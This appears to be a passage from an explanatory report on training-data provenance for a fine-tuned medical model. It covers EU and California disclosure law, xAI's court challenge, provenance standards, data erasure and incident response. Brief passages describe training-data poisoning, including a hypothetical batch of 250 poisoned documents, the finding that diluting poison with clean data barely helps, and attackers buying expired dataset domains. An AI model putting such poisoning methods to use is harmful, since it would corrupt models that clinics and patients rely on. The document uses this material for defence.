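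The guidance recommends that organisations classify data by sensitivity and match encryption and access controls to the classification. It doesn't list the fields a provenance record needs or specify who should see them. It also has no separate classification for provenance, although a provenance record can need different protection from the document it describes.

Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that one of its recommendations, adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, does little to weaken an attack.

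### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, as the AI Office (2025), the Commission body that enforces these rules, explained in a presentation while preparing the template for it. The final template, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), sets a "common minimal baseline" for the summary.

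The template has sections on the provider and model, the data sources and the processing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the required detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. Providers must give the most detail about scraped websites, listing the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed commercially from rightsholders, a provider states that it has licences and what kinds of content they cover, without naming the licensors. Private datasets that aren't publicly known need only a general description. A provider could therefore comply without naming Vendor V or the hospital.

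The company in the example probably doesn't have to publish this summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 100,000 documents would use far less.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand documents and issue fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates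 the requests to 24 August.

### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to the public there, including those released since 2022. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve items. These include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
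- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright
- any cleaning, and its purpose
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it

The law exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence. *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that the law has no exemption for trade secrets. It has none for confidential sources either. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own, so California's attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's unfair competition law.

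The vague wording resulted from a compromise. According to Haas, legislators had first required a "description of each dataset". They softened this because a developer's selection of datasets might be proprietary, and because too much detail could let competitors infer the exact data. Haas thinks a single summary of all the datasets may still fall short of the law's purpose. For example, a bare list of sources wouldn't show who supplied which dataset.

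This affects the most doubtful cell in the table, which hides the supplier from the public. If the medical model is open to the public in California, it is unclear whether "a healthcare provider" counts as disclosing a source. The law doesn't treat a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a model offered only to them might fall outside the law. The company should get legal advice before it promises a supplier anonymity, since it may be unable to keep that promise once the data is in the model.

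### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI claimed that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. The day after suing, xAI published its own short summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

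On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had argued from hypotheticals, without claiming that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Its free-speech argument was stronger, but the judge saw only a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, and xAI had to show that it was likely to.

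xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law therefore remained in force.

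The trade-secret claim looks weak when the summary is this general. Hattingh argues that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and says OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries. The speech claim could have wider effects. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that other states' AI disclosure laws could also be at risk if the court applied its strictest test for limits on speech.

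### Common fields for provenance

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies from several industries, released version 1.0 of its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. The standards define about twenty fields, grouped under source, provenance and use. They cover who issued a dataset, where the data originated, when and how it was generated, and what licences, consents and restrictions apply.

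These fields suit a buyer who must decide whether a dataset is lawful and fit for purpose. They describe a whole dataset, so the company could attach one completed form to each delivery, but the form wouldn't show what deduplication or labelling later did to individual documents. The fields don't protect against forgery, so the company would have to add its own signature to the form. The standards include a field for the data's confidentiality but no way to show different metadata to different readers. To protect the hospital, the company would have to enter a label instead of the hospital's name as the source.

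OASIS used the Alliance's work as the starting point for a formal standard. The main benefits are a public process and a shared machine-readable format, which lets a buyer's software check the fields that a vendor's software fills in. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at Red Hat, one of the committee's backers, wrote in 2025 that industry already wanted to use provenance in ways the unfinished standard didn't yet support. The draft that OASIS released for comment in May 2026 may still change, so a company that adopts it now should keep its own field names and translate them to the standard's on export.

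### Publishing widely or restricting access

Several groups backing AB 2013 want developers to disclose more about their training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large developers control what the public knows about AI systems, and that disclosure lets people make informed choices. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this without knowing about the data. Hattingh adds that information about sources can help people assess the risk of poisoning, and that some dangers may be discovered only after publication.

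Carlini and colleagues could check ten image datasets for expired domains because the publishers had released the lists of addresses. Several maintainers then added hashes. But an attacker could have used the same lists to choose which domains to buy. Publishing the lists helped defenders only because researchers studied them and maintainers acted on the findings.

xAI argues for secrecy on commercial grounds. The NSA's advice on classification and access control reflects security concerns, and the EU template makes room for trade secrets. Suppliers such as the hospital have an interest of their own, since publication could expose them to pressure or lawsuits over data they shared in good faith. Hattingh, who mostly favours disclosure, accepts that giving some of the information only to regulators might serve part of the public interest.

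Much of this disagreement comes from people having different fields of the record in mind. An outside researcher looking for poisoned data needs documents, hashes and some way to group them by origin. A host name or storage folder is useful to an intruder but almost useless to the researcher, so the company loses little by hiding it. Interests do conflict over suppliers' names and the choice of datasets, which matter to both competitors and the public.

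The laws also require much less disclosure than the argument about poison depends on. A summary under AB 2013 might describe the medical corpus as 50,000 to 200,000 documents from the web and licensed sources. A clinic could learn from this that the corpus includes a risky type of source, but nobody could use it to find the 250 poisoned documents in batch 17. Finding those requires access to the corpus, which the company could give to vetted researchers without publishing it.

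### Erasing data from an append-only record

An append-only ledger is designed to prevent erasure, but EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. The NSA recommends such a ledger only "where feasible", and accepts that organisations may need to delete older material. The medical corpus's records contain personal data because they name employees such as Kessler. A document hash can also be personal data, since it can reveal a patient to somebody who guesses the document's wording.

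The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. A blockchain is an append-only ledger that many computers copy, so the same conflict arises. The Board generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with data protection principles. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights. It warns that if the designers made no provision for erasure, erasing personal data could mean deleting the whole blockchain.

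Encrypting or hashing personal data doesn't generally take it outside the law, in the Board's view. Commitments offer a way out. If the company deletes both the original value and the random number, the commitment left in the ledger no longer reveals the value. The company should therefore keep names, documents and random numbers in an ordinary database and put only commitments in the ledger. Suppose a patient successfully asks it to erase a letter:

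1. The company uses the provenance records to find the letter and every copy, including backups.
2. It deletes the letter and the random number behind the letter's commitment.
3. It tells customers who received the letter to do the same.
4. It adds an entry to the ledger with the batch, the date and the reason, but nothing about the patient.

The Merkle tree still works afterwards, because the letter's leaf stays in place as a string that nobody can connect to anything. This requires every leaf to include a random number from the start. The "hash as stored" for a batch should also be the root of a small tree over its documents, because with a single hash of the entire batch, one erasure would make the other 499 documents impossible to verify.

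An attacker could misuse this procedure to destroy evidence of poisoning by deleting the documents and logging a fake request from a patient. The company should require a second signature from the person responsible for data protection, and the auditor should ask questions if many erasures affect one batch.

Deleting an employee's name is less urgent. The law lets companies keep data they need for legal claims or obligations, so Kessler's name could probably stay in the auditor's version for some years. The company should set a date for deleting it.

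The same law limits what the company can promise the hospital. People whose data a company holds can ask where it came from, and the company must tell them whatever it knows about the source. If a patient is still identifiable in the documents, the company may have to name the hospital to that patient.

None of this settles whether a company must also retrain a model that learned from the letter. The Board's guidelines concern blockchains, and nobody seems to have tested in court whether an erased commitment satisfies the law.

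### When a record proves false

Suppose an invoice check reveals that somebody recorded batch 17 as part of the web crawl. The company should take these steps, roughly in this order:

1. **Freeze.** Stop every training run that uses the corpus, and copy the records, server logs and latest published root to a place that the suspected account can't reach. Leave the false record as it is, because it is evidence, and add a correction that refers to it.
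2. **Trace.** Follow the graph forward from batch 17 to every model trained on it, including models that customers built. Then look for other records from the same account, machine or key since the last root that an auditor confirmed. One proven forgery makes the rest of that account's entries doubtful.
3. **Revoke.** Cancel the key if somebody stole it, and withdraw any certification that relied on the false record. Replace affected models with a version from before the batch arrived, or retrain without it.
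4. **Tell the right readers.** Customers need the batch label and an instruction to quarantine it. The auditor needs the full record. Clinics need to know which versions of the model to stop using and which kinds of answer to recheck.

A regulator may also have received figures based on the false record. According to Mondaq, companies can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information, so the company should correct the figures promptly rather than in the next report.

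### When a record leaks

The order of steps is different after a leak, because readers can keep copying the record until they lose access. The company should first close off access and find out whether the intruder could also write to the database. If so, it also has to treat the records as possibly false. It should then assume that an attacker will use every visible detail, and change the ones it can, such as passwords, delivery folders and the vendor's predictable Tuesday schedule.

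The company can't change the hospital's identity, so it should tell the hospital about the leak before customers or journalists hear of it. If the random numbers leaked too, anyone with an old copy of the records can open its commitments, and issuing new commitments won't help. The company should also avoid confirming guesses. If it tells the customers of all 31 suppliers that "one healthcare provider" is affected, or denies one name while refusing to comment on another, it gives readers a new clue.

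Under EU law, the company generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority once it knows that personal data has leaked, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A leaked record containing only Kessler's user name might not pose a high risk, but a list of hashes that reveals patients' test results probably would.
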